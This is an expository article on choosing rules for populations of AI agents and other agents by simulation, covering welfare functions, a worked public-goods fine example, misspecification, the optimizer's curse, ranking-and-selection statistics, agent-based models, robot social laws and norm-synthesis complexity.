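# Choosing rules for populations of AI agents by simulation

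## The problem: picking a rule by running it forward

Simulation-based rule design is a method for choosing the rules for a population of agents. A designer writes down several candidate rules, runs a computer model of the population under each one, scores the outcomes, and adopts the rule with the best score. Economists have used computation in this way, alongside theory, to design markets. Researchers now also apply it to populations of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision and may trade, bargain or share resources with one another. A *rule* is anything the designer fixes that shapes what the agents may do or what they gain, such as a tax schedule, an auction format or a written code of conduct. Economists call this a mechanism or an institution.

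Building each agent well does not determine how a group of them will behave. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, give the example of a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio report of whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten keep fishing and come home with a catch. If nobody fines the ten or thinks worse of them, the captains who turned back learn that restraint costs a day's income, and fewer may turn back next time. Bariach and Law expect AI agents from different companies to face the same pressure, in settings that so far have neither fines nor reputations. A fine would make it less profitable to keep fishing. Before introducing one, a designer could try to work out by computer simulation how large it should be and what else the captains might do in response.

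### Five steps and a formula

The procedure goes like this:

1. List the candidate rules. The list may hold three tax schedules, or every schedule that some set of numbers can describe.
2. Build a *simulator* and fill it with agents. The simulator is the program that plays out the population under a rule. It comprises the environment, the payoffs and a model of how the agents behave.
3. Switch on one rule and let the agents respond. Each run leaves a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states and actions.
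4. Score the trajectory with a *welfare function*, a formula that turns it into one number.
5. Do this for every candidate and keep the rule with the highest average score.

Write R for the list of rules, S(r) for the simulator with rule r switched on, τ for a trajectory and W for the welfare function. The designer then picks:

chosen rule = argmax over r in R of E[ W(τ) ], where τ ~ S(r)

Here "argmax" means the r that makes the quantity after it largest, E means the average over chance, and "τ ~ S(r)" means that the simulator generates the trajectory τ under rule r. The *planner*, which is the designer or a program acting for the designer, proposes rules and receives W as its reward. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that unfolds over time, in which W adds up all the agents' rewards at each step and gives later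 steps less weight.

The designer averages over many runs because one run proves little. Tilbury (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy*, cites an economic model that produced three different paths of interest rates from identical starting conditions. It also cites a warning from the economists LeBaron and Winker that repeated runs of nearly the same model can support quite different policy recommendations. The error of an average over n independent runs shrinks only as 1/√n, so the designer needs a hundred times as many runs to distinguish two rules whose scores are ten times closer together.

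Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, break S(r) down by writing an execution as Run(L, C, Π, ξ), where L is the institution, C is what the agents and their environment are capable of, Π is the population's objectives, beliefs and decision rules, and ξ is chance. The designer chooses L but has to estimate the other three. A coherent rule can still be impossible to carry out with the available C, or it can be feasible and still do badly with a particular Π.

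Most of the difficulty is in step 3. In an *agent-based model*, the designer writes each agent's behavioural rules, lets many agents interact and observes the aggregate outcome. Tilbury reports the objection that hand-written behaviour carries the modeller's biases into the result. In *reinforcement learning*, the agents learn their behaviour by trial and error, changing it to increase a numerical reward. In *two-level learning*, the planner also learns, adjusting the rule while the agents adjust to it. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to income tax.

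A *language-model agent* gets its actions from a large language model that reads a text description of the agent's situation. The rule for such agents can itself be text, in the form of a *constitution*, which is a set of written rules included in the instructions of every agent in the population. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a constitution instructing agents to help their team, never attack or steal, and communicate truthfully, and another instructing them to sabotage the opposing team and hoard what they gather.

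In all these versions the planner moves first. Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a choice and followers respond to it. *Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition for AI-based policy-making in which the leader makes the choice that serves it best, assuming that every follower will give its *best response*, the behaviour that serves that follower best given the rule and what the others do. The planner therefore judges a rule by its score after the agents have responded.

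### A shared pool and a fine

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, had language-model agents play a game small enough to work out by hand. Six agents receive 10 tokens each. Each agent can put any number of its tokens into a shared pool and keep the rest. The game multiplies the pool by m and splits the result equally among the six. Their version lasts 40 rounds and lets agents pay to punish one another. The version here uses a single round and a fixed fine to keep the arithmetic simple.

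When m = 1.5 and everyone contributes all their tokens, the pool grows from 60 tokens to 90 and each agent receives 15. But each contributed token becomes 1.5 tokens split six ways, so the giver gets back 0.25 and loses 0.75, whatever the others do. An agent that keeps its 10 tokens while the other five contribute theirs ends with 10 + 75/6 = 22.5, and the others end with 12.5 each. So nobody contributes, and the population's total stays at 60 tokens.

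Suppose the planner fines each agent 1 token for every token it withholds. A withheld token is now worth 1 − 1 = 0 to its owner and a contributed one is still worth 0.25, so full contribution becomes the best response. Nobody pays a fine, and the agents' 60 tokens become 90. If welfare is the number of tokens the agents hold at the end, the fine raises it by 30.

At m = 0.75 a contributed token returns 0.125 to its giver. That is still more than 0, so the fined agents again contribute everything, but this time the pool shrinks their 60 tokens to 45. The fine changes the agents' behaviour as effectively as before, but now it makes them worse off, because without it they would have kept all 60.

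Suppose the real m is 1.5 and the simulator uses that value, but the designer recorded the agents' behaviour before there was any fine and kept it fixed in the simulation. Every simulated agent then keeps withholding 10 tokens, pays 10 in fines and ends with nothing. The scores are 60 without the fine and 0 with it. (If W also counts the fine money, both rules score 60.) Either way, the designer has no reason to choose the fine, which would have produced 90 in the real setting. The difference of 30 tokens is the designer's *regret*, the welfare lost by using the chosen rule instead of the rule that is best in the real setting.

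Suppose instead that the simulated agents respond perfectly, but the simulator has m = 1.5 and the real value is 0.75. The fine scores 90 against 60 in simulation, so the designer adopts it. The real population then ends with 45 tokens when it could have had 60, a regret of 15. More runs would not expose the mistake, because every run uses the same wrong m. Niranjani and colleagues saw this kind of reversal in their own game, where a constitution that did best at m = 1.5 did worst at m = 0.75. Both the frozen agents and the wrong m are cases of *misspecification*, which means any difference between the simulator and the real setting that affects outcomes.

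If the agents know m, the planner can avoid the loss from getting m wrong by handing the fine money back in six equal shares. Withholding a token then yields 1 − 1 + 1/6, about 0.17, and contributing it yields m/6. The agents therefore contribute exactly when m is above 1, which is also when contributing makes the population richer.

| Rule | Tokens at the end, m = 1.5 | Tokens at the end, m = 0.75 |
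| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine | 60 | 60 |
| Fine of 1 per withheld token | 90 | 45 |
| Same fine, money returned in equal shares | 90 | 60 |

The five-step procedure gives the designer no reason to prefer the refunded fine, though. Both fines score 90 in a simulator with m = 1.5, and the formula doesn't account for how well the refunded fine also does at m = 0.75.

### Proving a rule, or trying it out

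The pool game can be solved without a simulator. If the fine is f per withheld token and the money is not returned to the agents, an agent gets 1 − f from a token it withholds and m/6 from one it contributes, so it contributes everything whenever f is greater than 1 − m/6. This is a simple example of classical mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules with provable properties. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 economics prize for founding the theory. In awarding the prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) described the theory's question as which mechanism best achieves a goal, such as social welfare or private profit, when people have private information and may use it for their own ends.

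A proof covers every value of m, whereas a simulated run covers only the value it was given. The proof still assumes that agents want only tokens, know m, and make no side deals. A simulator also needs assumptions about payoffs and motives, and these are harder to spot in a program than in three lines of algebra. In exchange, simulation can be used in more settings. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe classical mechanism design as a one-shot problem whose optimum the theorist should find in closed form. They contrast it with a repeated search for better rules in environments that run for many steps, and they don't claim that the result of this search is optimal.

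Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, defends that exchange by comparing it to bridge-building. The simple model of a suspension bridge, with rigid beams and no force but gravity, is elegant and general. But the builder also has to deal with metal, soil, wind and water, and must explore many of the questions they raise with physical or computational models. Roth had led the redesign of the clearinghouse that matches new American doctors to hospital posts. Couples were one complication, because how good a job is for one partner can depend on what the other finds in the same city. His team combined theory with computation, experiments and the history of the market. The clearinghouse adopted the new algorithm in 1997 and has since used it to place more than 20,000 doctors a year.

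In the same market, the profession tried rules on the real population. By the 1940s hospitals were hiring students two years before graduation. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts and references until a set date. Hiring stopped moving earlier, but students who held one offer while on the waiting list for a better one now put off answering until the last moment, then decided in haste, and some went back on their word. Several years of changing the deadlines did not help. The profession then set up a central clearinghouse, whose first algorithm gave participants such bad incentives that the organisers soon replaced it. The version that lasted dates from 1951. Every failed attempt harmed real doctors and hospitals, and the harm can be much greater. Roth also recalls California's electricity market, where a hybrid of regulated and unregulated prices pushed utility companies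 to the verge of bankruptcy.

Still, a live trial uses the true m and the true agents, and no simulator is guaranteed to match them. In *The Economist as Plumber*, Duflo (2017) argues that models give policy designers very little guidance about which details will matter, so designers should expect to keep adjusting a rule after launch. The refunded fine is one such detail. Simulation makes most sense for screening rules before a live trial, when failed trials are expensive and the setting is too complicated for a proof.

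### When the real agents are programs

A simulated AI agent can be the same program that will later act under the rule, whereas a simulated taxpayer is only a model of a person. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that source code determines how an AI agent behaves, so one can sometimes predict the agent by running a copy of it. For a planner, this could remove much of the guesswork about Π, but it would not correct errors in the rest of the simulator. If the simulator used the wrong m, the designer would still arrive at the wrong fine, even with perfect copies of all six agents.

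Running copies costs money, and an agent may use randomness that nobody can predict. If a program plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, you can learn those probabilities from a copy, but not the program's next move. This is a serious problem for an opponent but only a mild one for a planner, who just needs the average over many runs.

The agent's owner poses a greater problem. Kovařík and colleagues describe a lender, Alice, who can entrust $100,000 to a robot belonging to Bob. If the robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000; if it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 and Bob gains it. Alice may pay $2,000 to learn the robot's probability of cooperating. Bob does better with a robot that cooperates slightly more than 83.3 per cent of the time, the point at which Alice's expected gain from lending turns positive, than with one that always cooperates. But Alice's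 expected gain is then too small to cover the price of the test, so she has no reason to run it, and in the only equilibrium she refuses to lend. Bob chooses his robot knowing that Alice can test it. If a planner asks owners for copies of their agents, and the owners know that the simulation will decide the rule, they have the same motive to choose which agents to submit with the test in mind.

Copies also go out of date. Developers update agents, owners retrain or replace them, and a new rule gives both a reason to do so. *Adaptation* is any change in the agents' behaviour in response to a rule, whether through learning, strategy, retraining or replacement. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that findings about current agents may not hold for the next generation, that people may reprogram an agent's preferences, and that small differences in behaviour can grow large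 when many agents react to one another. In the pool game, an exact copy of a program that always contributes nothing would still reproduce the frozen-agent error in full, because the original's owner, fined 10 tokens in the first round, would presumably soon replace it.

Finally, owners can copy agents in the real setting as well as in the simulator, which changes the population the rule has to govern. At m = 1.5, a fine of 0.8 is enough for six agents, because the threshold is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. With twelve agents, each concerned only with its own tokens, the threshold rises to 1 − 1.5/12 = 0.875, so all twelve keep their tokens and pay the fine. Someone also has to decide how the rules classify a copy. Gurney and Morstatter ran 64 route-planning tasks under three institutions that treated copied agents as new independent suppliers, as licensed capacity belonging to the original owner, or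 as successors sharing the original's duties. The routes and completion times were identical in all three runs, but the institutions differed in who counted as a participant, who owed the work and who received the payment. A welfare function based only on routes and times would give all three the same score.

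## What kinds of rule are searched, and how a run is scored

To use the formula, the designer must choose the list R of candidate rules and the welfare function W. Both choices limit what a search can find. A program can only propose rules it can represent, and it can only distinguish two rules if W gives them different numbers.

### Writing a rule so that a program can search over it

The simplest form is a list of numbers. In the tax model of Zheng and colleagues, a schedule consists of seven rates τ, one for each income bracket, and an agent with income z pays

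T(z) = τ₁ × (part of z in bracket 1) + … + τ₇ × (part of z in bracket 7)

Each of the seven rates can be any multiple of 5 per cent from 0 to 100, which makes 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, possible schedules. Similar rates usually make similar rules, so a search can improve a schedule in small steps. But Zheng and colleagues fixed the bracket boundaries in advance, and the tax depends only on income, so no schedule can tax a trader differently from a builder who earns the same amount.

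A rule can also be a function that takes in the state of the market and returns a decision. For example, an online marketplace could use sellers' current prices to decide which sellers to show to buyers. The function may have one adjustable number, as in "show every seller whose price is within 10 per cent of the lowest", or thousands, as in a neural network. It can respond to what agents do only through its inputs. If its only inputs are today's prices, it can't distinguish a seller whose costs have risen from one that is colluding with a rival.

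Some rules don't come in degrees. A designer choosing whether an auction's winner pays its own bid or the second-highest bid has to try both. The number of options grows quickly when rules combine. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (2024) considers six norms that a government can switch on or off, and runs each of the 64 combinations ten times. Twenty such norms would give more than a million combinations.

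Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, use a fixed set of four norms with twelve adjustable numbers in total. Their simulated society has 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade tax. One norm sets the tax rate for each of five wealth groups, and another divides the common fund among the groups after it has grown by 5 per cent. The remaining two set the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine. The search can remove the fine by setting it to zero, but it can't add a fifth norm, such as a reward for reporting evaders.

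A constitution has no such limit, because it can contain anything people can put into words. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, each rule has a name, a few sentences of guidance and a priority that settles conflicts with other rules. A small edit to the text may change the agents' behaviour a great deal or not at all. There is no formula for turning one text into a slightly better one, so a language model proposes the edits. Written rules also may not be followed. Montes and Sierra call a norm *regimented* when the system makes it impossible to break. A simulator can collect a tax whatever the agent does, but a language model may misread or ignore an instruction. A constitution's score therefore depends on both the text and the model that reads it.

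### Formulas for welfare

Economists often score an outcome by a weighted sum of utilities:

W = ω₁u₁ + ω₂u₂ + … + ω_N u_N

Here u is how well off an agent is and ω is the weight it gets. Zheng and colleagues set u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L, where C is the number of coins the agent has, L is the labour it has done, and a positive η makes each extra coin worth less than the one before. They weighted agents by the inverse of their income, so that poorer agents counted for more.

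Their other score multiplies equality by productivity. It uses the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

Gini = (sum of |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × total coins)

equality = 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1)

W = equality × total coins

The index is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and (N − 1)/N when one agent holds everything, so the correction makes equality run from 1 down to 0. Multiplying the formula out gives a simpler version:

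W = 2/(N − 1) × (sum, over every pair of agents, of the poorer one's coins)

Extra coins for the richest agent add nothing to the score, because that agent is never the poorer one in a pair. The fall in equality exactly cancels the rise in productivity. An extra coin for the poorest agent adds 2 to the score. The score does not include labour, so two rules that produce the same coins get the same score even if one makes everybody work twice as long.

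Markets are often scored by *consumer surplus*, which is the most each buyer would have paid minus the price, summed over all purchases. Someone who would have paid 10 and pays 7 contributes 3. Sellers' profits don't count, so cutting the price to 6 raises the score by 1 even though the cut only moves money from seller to buyer. The designer of a simulation knows what buyers would have paid because the designer wrote it into the program, but in a real market it has to be estimated from what people buy.

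A composite score adds up unlike things with fixed weights. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions* uses

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

where P is the share of the group's projects completed, V is the share of agents alive at the end and C is the frequency of attacks and thefts. The weights are a poor guide to what drives the score. In this game the environment itself eliminates four of the six agents, so V can't exceed one third, and every run without killings gets exactly 0.1 from it. Survival has a larger weight than conflict, yet it can't separate two peaceful constitutions. The floor at zero also hides differences between bad rules and worse ones.

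Different scores can rank the same rules differently. Suppose three agents end with 60, 20 and 10 coins under rule A, and with 30, 25 and 20 under rule B. Assume each agent's utility is its number of coins.

| Score | Rule A | Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of utilities, equal weights | 90 | 75 |
| Sum of utilities, inverse-income weights adding up to 1 | 18 | 24.3 |
| Equality times productivity | 40 | 65 |

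Changing only the weights reverses the ranking. Zheng and colleagues also saw a reversal between their two scores. A tax schedule based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez always beat the US federal schedule on weighted utilities, but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

### Scoring a norm against a value

A designer may start from a word such as "equality" and have no formula yet. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, proposed a way to get from one to the other. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to the next. A norm changes where the actions lead. Under a 20 per cent tax, for instance, receiving a salary leads to a state in which the worker has only 80 per cent of it. A value is a preference between states: Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much better s′ is than s according to that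 value. The alignment of a norm with the value is the average preference over every step of every trajectory that is possible under the norm:

alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over all steps of all trajectories) / (total number of steps)

Listing every trajectory is rarely feasible, so they sample random ones of a fixed length.

If the preference is a simple difference, Prf(s, s′) = f(s′) − f(s), adding up the steps cancels the intermediate states and leaves f(last state) − f(first state). Montes and Sierra define alignment as the expected value of f in the last state of a run. For equality, f is 1 − 2 × Gini, and for fairness, it is 2 × (share of evaders who end in the poorest fifth) − 1. Under this definition, a famine halfway through a run does not lower the score if the population recovers by the end. Montes and Sierra mention averaging over all the states, or taking the worst one, as alternatives.

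When runs differ in length, the score depends on how steps are averaged. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, average within each trajectory first and then across trajectories. If one run collapses after a single step scored −1 and another lasts nine steps scored +0.2 each, pooling all ten steps gives (−1 + 1.8)/10 = +0.08, while averaging run by run gives (−1 + 0.2)/2 = −0.4. Pooling can therefore make a rule that sometimes destroys the population early appear aligned.

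Which norm scores best can also depend on how the designer defines equality. Sierra and colleagues tested three tax norms on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One norm had no tax, one took a third of every gain, and one was a progressive tax, which took a larger share of larger gains. They defined four versions of a player's preference about equality, from wanting equal gains to wanting its own gain regardless of equality. For a player that always cooperates, the progressive tax ranked first under the strictest version and last under the most selfish one. All three norms tied under the two versions in between.

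In both models, the agents don't adjust their behaviour to the norm. Sierra and colleagues' players choose at random from the available moves whatever the tax, and Montes and Sierra's evaders keep evading however large the fine. The alignment figures therefore measure a norm's effect when behaviour is fixed, as in the pool game with frozen agents. The definition of alignment would work equally well with agents that do adjust.

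### Who chooses the weights

In Montes and Sierra's tax society, the norms that scored highest on equality (0.95) scored −0.28 on fairness, because most of the evaders ended up as the richest agents. The norms that scored highest on fairness (0.93) scored 0.60 on equality. Maximising the product of the two scores gave 0.71 on equality and 0.88 on fairness, while maximising the lower of the two gave 0.74 on each. Neither of these compromises is better on both values, so further simulation cannot settle which to adopt.

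Montes and Sierra let the system designer decide what each value means in the setting at hand. Serramià (2021), in *Value-aligned norm selection*, argues that the norms chosen should be the ones that best fit the society's own value preferences. That seems the better principle when the designer doesn't have to live under the rule, but the designer must still choose how to combine the agents' ratings. Suppose one agent rates a rule 1 on security and 0 on privacy, and another rates it 0 and 1. Taking each agent's lower rating and then averaging over agents gives 0. Averaging each value over agents first and then taking the lower average gives 0.5. Sierra and colleagues point out that the order makes no difference if every step is a plain average, but a plain average lets a large gain on one value offset a disaster on another.

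A third option is to leave the values uncombined. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) treats each value as a separate objective and searches for norms that optimise them all at the same time, whether or not they are compatible. Such a search can return a set of rules, none of which can be improved on one value without a loss on another. People then choose between outcomes, which is probably easier than choosing between weights in the abstract. With ten values, though, the set may be too large to be much help.

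*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions* bases its weights on moral theory, with productivity representing total welfare and survival representing concern for the worst off. Its ranking of three constitutions stayed the same under all 27 combinations of weights tested. This is weak evidence that the choice of weights doesn't matter, because no set of positive weights could have changed the order. The top constitution did at least as well as the other two on productivity, survival and conflict, and the second did at least as well as the third. A better test would repeat the whole search under each set of weights to see whether it finds a different constitution.

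### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose 30 rules each have a true score of 0.50. Scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the designer averages two runs per rule. Each average then has a standard error of 0.05/√2, or about 0.035. The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The winning rule's average will therefore exceed its true score by about 2.04 × 0.035 ≈ 0.07. This excess grows with the number of rules searched, from about 0.03 with three rules to about 0.11 with a thousand.

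Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Each average is unbiased by itself, but picking the highest favours rules that had lucky runs. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the expected value of the highest score is at least as large as the highest expected score. The overestimate shrinks when the true scores lie further apart, since luck then has less say in which rule wins. (Smith and Winkler had to correct their figures for this in 2007, because of an error in their own simulation, but the pattern held.)

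A rule with an inflated score can still be as good a choice as any other. In the example, the regret is zero because all 30 rules are equally good. The inflation does harm if the designer compares the winner's 0.57 with a reliable 0.50 for the rule already in force, and goes to the trouble of switching for no gain. Noise can also lead to the wrong choice. If two rules truly differ by 0.05, with the same noise and two runs each, the worse one scores higher about 16 per cent of the time.

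In automatic searches over text, the best-scoring candidate can look like an improvement by chance. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examines GEPA, a program that rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. In one test on 100 questions, GEPA compared nine candidates and found an improvement of 1.3 percentage points. Chance alone would typically have made the best of nine look 2.6 points better.

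The simplest remedy is to run the winner again with new random seeds and report only the new average. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions* gives 0.577 as the peak score in its search, from two runs, and 0.556 as the mean of ten. The ten include the two from the search, so if those two averaged 0.577, the other eight averaged about 0.551. The paper also gives 0.570 as the highest of the ten, which is inconsistent with a peak of 0.577, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Holding back part of a fixed stock of runs can instead make the reported score too low, as *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (2026) notes. One reason is that the designer then selects on fewer runs and may choose a worse rule than the full stock would have found.

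Fresh runs correct for chance in the original scores, but they come from the same simulator and so share its errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that a search can exploit errors in a fitted model too, and that even fitting a second model on separate data doesn't reliably expose the false gains. Eleven of the papers it surveyed (21 per cent) set data aside to test their predictive model but still reported the gains estimated by the training model.

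Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that adjusts each estimate for how much of the spread is likely to be noise. In a simple version, the designer pulls every score towards the average of all the candidates. If half the variance between scores is noise, each score moves halfway to the average. When every rule has had the same number of runs, this corrects the winner's score without changing which rule wins.

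The designer can choose between rules more reliably by running them all on the same list of random seeds. Each rule then faces the same maps and starting positions, so a favourable map helps all of them. If this gives paired runs a correlation of 0.75, the chance of picking the worse of the two rules above falls from 16 to about 2 per cent. The benefit may be smaller with language-model agents, because two constitutions give the model different text and the runs soon diverge. The list also has to be long enough that no rule wins merely because it suits one map.

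*Ranking and selection* is the branch of statistics that deals with how many runs each candidate should get. It began in the 1950s with grain yields and drug treatments. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, divide its methods into two families. Fixed-precision methods continue until the chance of having picked the best candidate reaches a target such as 95 per cent. No method can promise this when two candidates are almost tied, so the designer also states an *indifference zone* δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. For two rules with independent runs, the number needed for each is about

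n = 2 × (1.645 × σ/δ)²

where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and 1.645 corresponds to the 95 per cent target. With σ = 0.05 and δ = 0.02, that is 34 runs per rule, or 9 with shared seeds and the same correlation of 0.75. Fixed-budget methods take the total number of runs as given and decide how to divide it, often revising the division as results come in. The classic procedures handled fewer than 500 candidates, so a designer facing 1.8 billion tax schedules would use them to compare finalists.

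Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue for a third family, which minimises the cost of the runs plus the expected loss from choosing wrongly. They question using the same target whether a run costs a hundredth of a cent or $100,000. The constitution search used about 180 simulations and $50 to $100 in model fees, or roughly 30 to 55 cents per simulation. Running each of its roughly 90 candidates ten times instead of twice would have added $200 to $400.

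## Simulations whose agents follow written behavioural rules

The oldest way to supply a simulator with agents is to write down how each one behaves. Tilbury traces the simulation of economic policy back to 1960, when researchers worked through a model of a US recession by hand. Much later, the EURACE project set out to model the entire European economy, with households, firms and banks as separate agents. Economists used it to study labour-market policies, but according to Tilbury it succeeded only in narrow scenarios, and its size caused problems the modellers had not fully foreseen.

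### From survey answers to a policy

Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Focused Agent-Based Modeling Using RL Behavioral Models*, describe a smaller model, of flu vaccination. Its agents are about 10,000 simulated residents of Portland, Oregon, linked by a network of daily contacts that matches the city's statistics. Before each flu season, every adult decides whether to get vaccinated. Flu then spreads through the network, and afterwards the agents adjust their chance of getting vaccinated the next year. In the full model that chance is

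chance = a × experience + b × health workers' advice + c × circumstances

where the weights a, b and c add up to 1, and "circumstances" covers things like cost and convenience. The modellers used internet surveys of a representative US panel to estimate how people's experiences and beliefs change their behaviour.

An agent's experience includes what happened to its contacts. Suppose Ana skipped the vaccine and stayed well, so her own season scores 0.1 in favour of vaccination. Most of her friends also skipped it and caught flu, so their season scores 0.9. If she gives her own season a weight of 0.6 and her friends' a weight of 0.4, the combined score for the season is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. The model then combines this score with those from her earlier seasons, giving older ones less weight.

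To compare two policies, a designer changes the inputs that each would affect. Suppose a low-income household gives advice a weight of 0.1 and circumstances a weight of 0.5. Reminders from doctors that raise the advice term by 0.3 increase its chance of vaccination by 3 percentage points, while free vaccines that raise the circumstances term by 0.3 increase it by 15. The simulation also includes feedback between seasons, which this arithmetic omits. If more people get vaccinated, fewer of the rest catch flu and regret their choice, so uptake may fall again the next year. After running both policies over many seasons, the designer would recommend the one that prevents more infections for its cost.

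Osoba and colleagues don't take this last step, because they built their experiments to test learning agents. They also simplified the model so that agents decide from experience alone. In that version, neither reminders nor free vaccines would have any effect, so it could not rank the two policies. They warn that small changes to behavioural rules can sometimes lead to qualitatively different predictions for the whole population.

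### Social laws for robots

Computer scientists studied the same problem with agents that they could program. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz began publishing on it in 1992. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), they mention a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated each one would have little time for anything else. A *social law* such as "keep to the right" prevents head-on collisions without negotiation if every programmer follows it.

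They designed several such laws for robots on a grid of n by n points. The simplest makes every robot follow one snaking path through the whole grid. The robots never collide, but one may need about n² steps to reach a point next to it. A better law lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and adds special rules for leaving the lanes. The robots must be able to sense their immediate neighbours. A trip that would take t steps on an empty grid then takes about t + 2n. With a few dozen robots on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, a trip of 1,000 steps would take roughly 3,000, whereas the snaking path could take a million.

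These are proofs, so they cover every sequence of destinations without any simulation. Shoham and Tennenholtz also define what a program should look for when nobody can design the law by hand. They pick out a set of important states and call a law *useful* if every agent can get from any of these states to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with. Several laws may pass this test, and *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing the one that constrains the agents least.

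### Why a fitting norm is hard to find

Finding a useful law is *NP-complete*, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but a method that could always find one quickly could also be used to solve a large family of other hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, by Galimullin and Kuijer, shows that the problem remains NP-complete for a richer class of laws, whose conditions can refer to what groups of agents can bring about.

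A designer might try to avoid the difficulty by learning from examples. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, start from a set of trajectories, each labelled good or bad. They look for one *conditional norm*, made up of a trigger, a prohibited state and a deadline. An agent violates the norm if it reaches the prohibited state after the trigger and before the deadline. For example, a norm might prohibit a car from exceeding 30 km/h (prohibited state) after it enters a school zone (trigger) until it passes the exit sign (deadline). The norm fits if every bad trajectory violates it and no good one does.

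A norm specifies whether each state in the data is a trigger, whether it is prohibited and whether it is a deadline, so 20 different states allow 2⁶⁰ possible norms, more than a billion billion. A problem can have many possible solutions and still be easy, so Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that this one is hard by translating 3SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into it. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

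In the translation, the main trajectories run from a trigger state s to a prohibited state t. Each variable x gets two further states, "x true" and "x false", and counting one of them as a deadline corresponds to choosing that value:

- A good trajectory s, "x false", "x true", t requires at least one of the two to be a deadline, since otherwise it would violate the norm.
- A bad trajectory s, "x false", t, s, "x true", t requires at least one of them not to be a deadline. Together with the first trajectory, this makes exactly one of them a deadline.
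- A good trajectory s, "x true", "y false", "z true", t requires at least one of its three middle states to be a deadline, which is the example condition above.

A few more trajectories fix the roles of s and t, and a fitting norm then exists exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. Finding the smallest change that makes an existing norm fit is also NP-complete.

The result concerns the worst case, and many practical cases may be easy. But a designer can't count on a program that always finds a fitting norm quickly, and will often have to accept a good norm found by trial and error. Sometimes no conditional norm fits at all. For example, no norm of this form can separate a good trajectory that passes through states 1, 2 and 3 from a bad one that stays in state 1 for an extra step.

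### IRON at a traffic junction

Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, published a trial-and-error method in 2013. Their program, IRON, watches agents interact and proposes norms when something goes wrong. It doesn't need a list of every possible state, only a way to recognise a bad outcome. They tested it on a simulated junction of two roads, with three cars entering at every tick of the clock. Each driver sees three cells: to the left, in front and to the right. IRON starts with no norms and repeats these steps:

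1. Look for collisions.
2. For each collision, take what a driver could see one tick earlier and create a norm that tells cars to stop in that situation.
3. Score the norms. If cars obeyed a norm A times without colliding and B times with a collision, its effectiveness is A/(A + 5B). If they disobeyed it C times with a collision and D times without, its necessity is 2C/(2C + D). IRON keeps running averages of both.
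4. Drop a norm if either score stays below 0.2. If all the specific versions of a more general norm stay above 0.6 on both scores, replace them with the general one.
5. Send the current norms to the cars.

If cars obeyed a norm 20 times without colliding and once with a collision, its effectiveness is 20/25 = 0.8. If they disobeyed it ten times and collided in four of those, its necessity is 8/14, or about 0.57. IRON can measure necessity only because some cars break the norms. In the main experiment, cars ignored them in 30 per cent of their decisions.

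A norm specifies one of six options for each of three cells (a car heading in one of four directions, no car, or anything), which makes 6³ = 216 possible norms and about 10⁶⁵ possible sets of norms. In one typical run, IRON tried only 16 norms and 20 sets. The first collision came at tick 13, and by tick 3,349 IRON had settled on four norms, which then stayed unchanged for 10,000 ticks. One requires a car to stop for any car coming from its left. Drivers who ignored it usually crashed, and its necessity was 0.90. Another requires a car to stop when a car just ahead is going the same way. Its necessity was only 0.33, but without it cars would occasionally collide.

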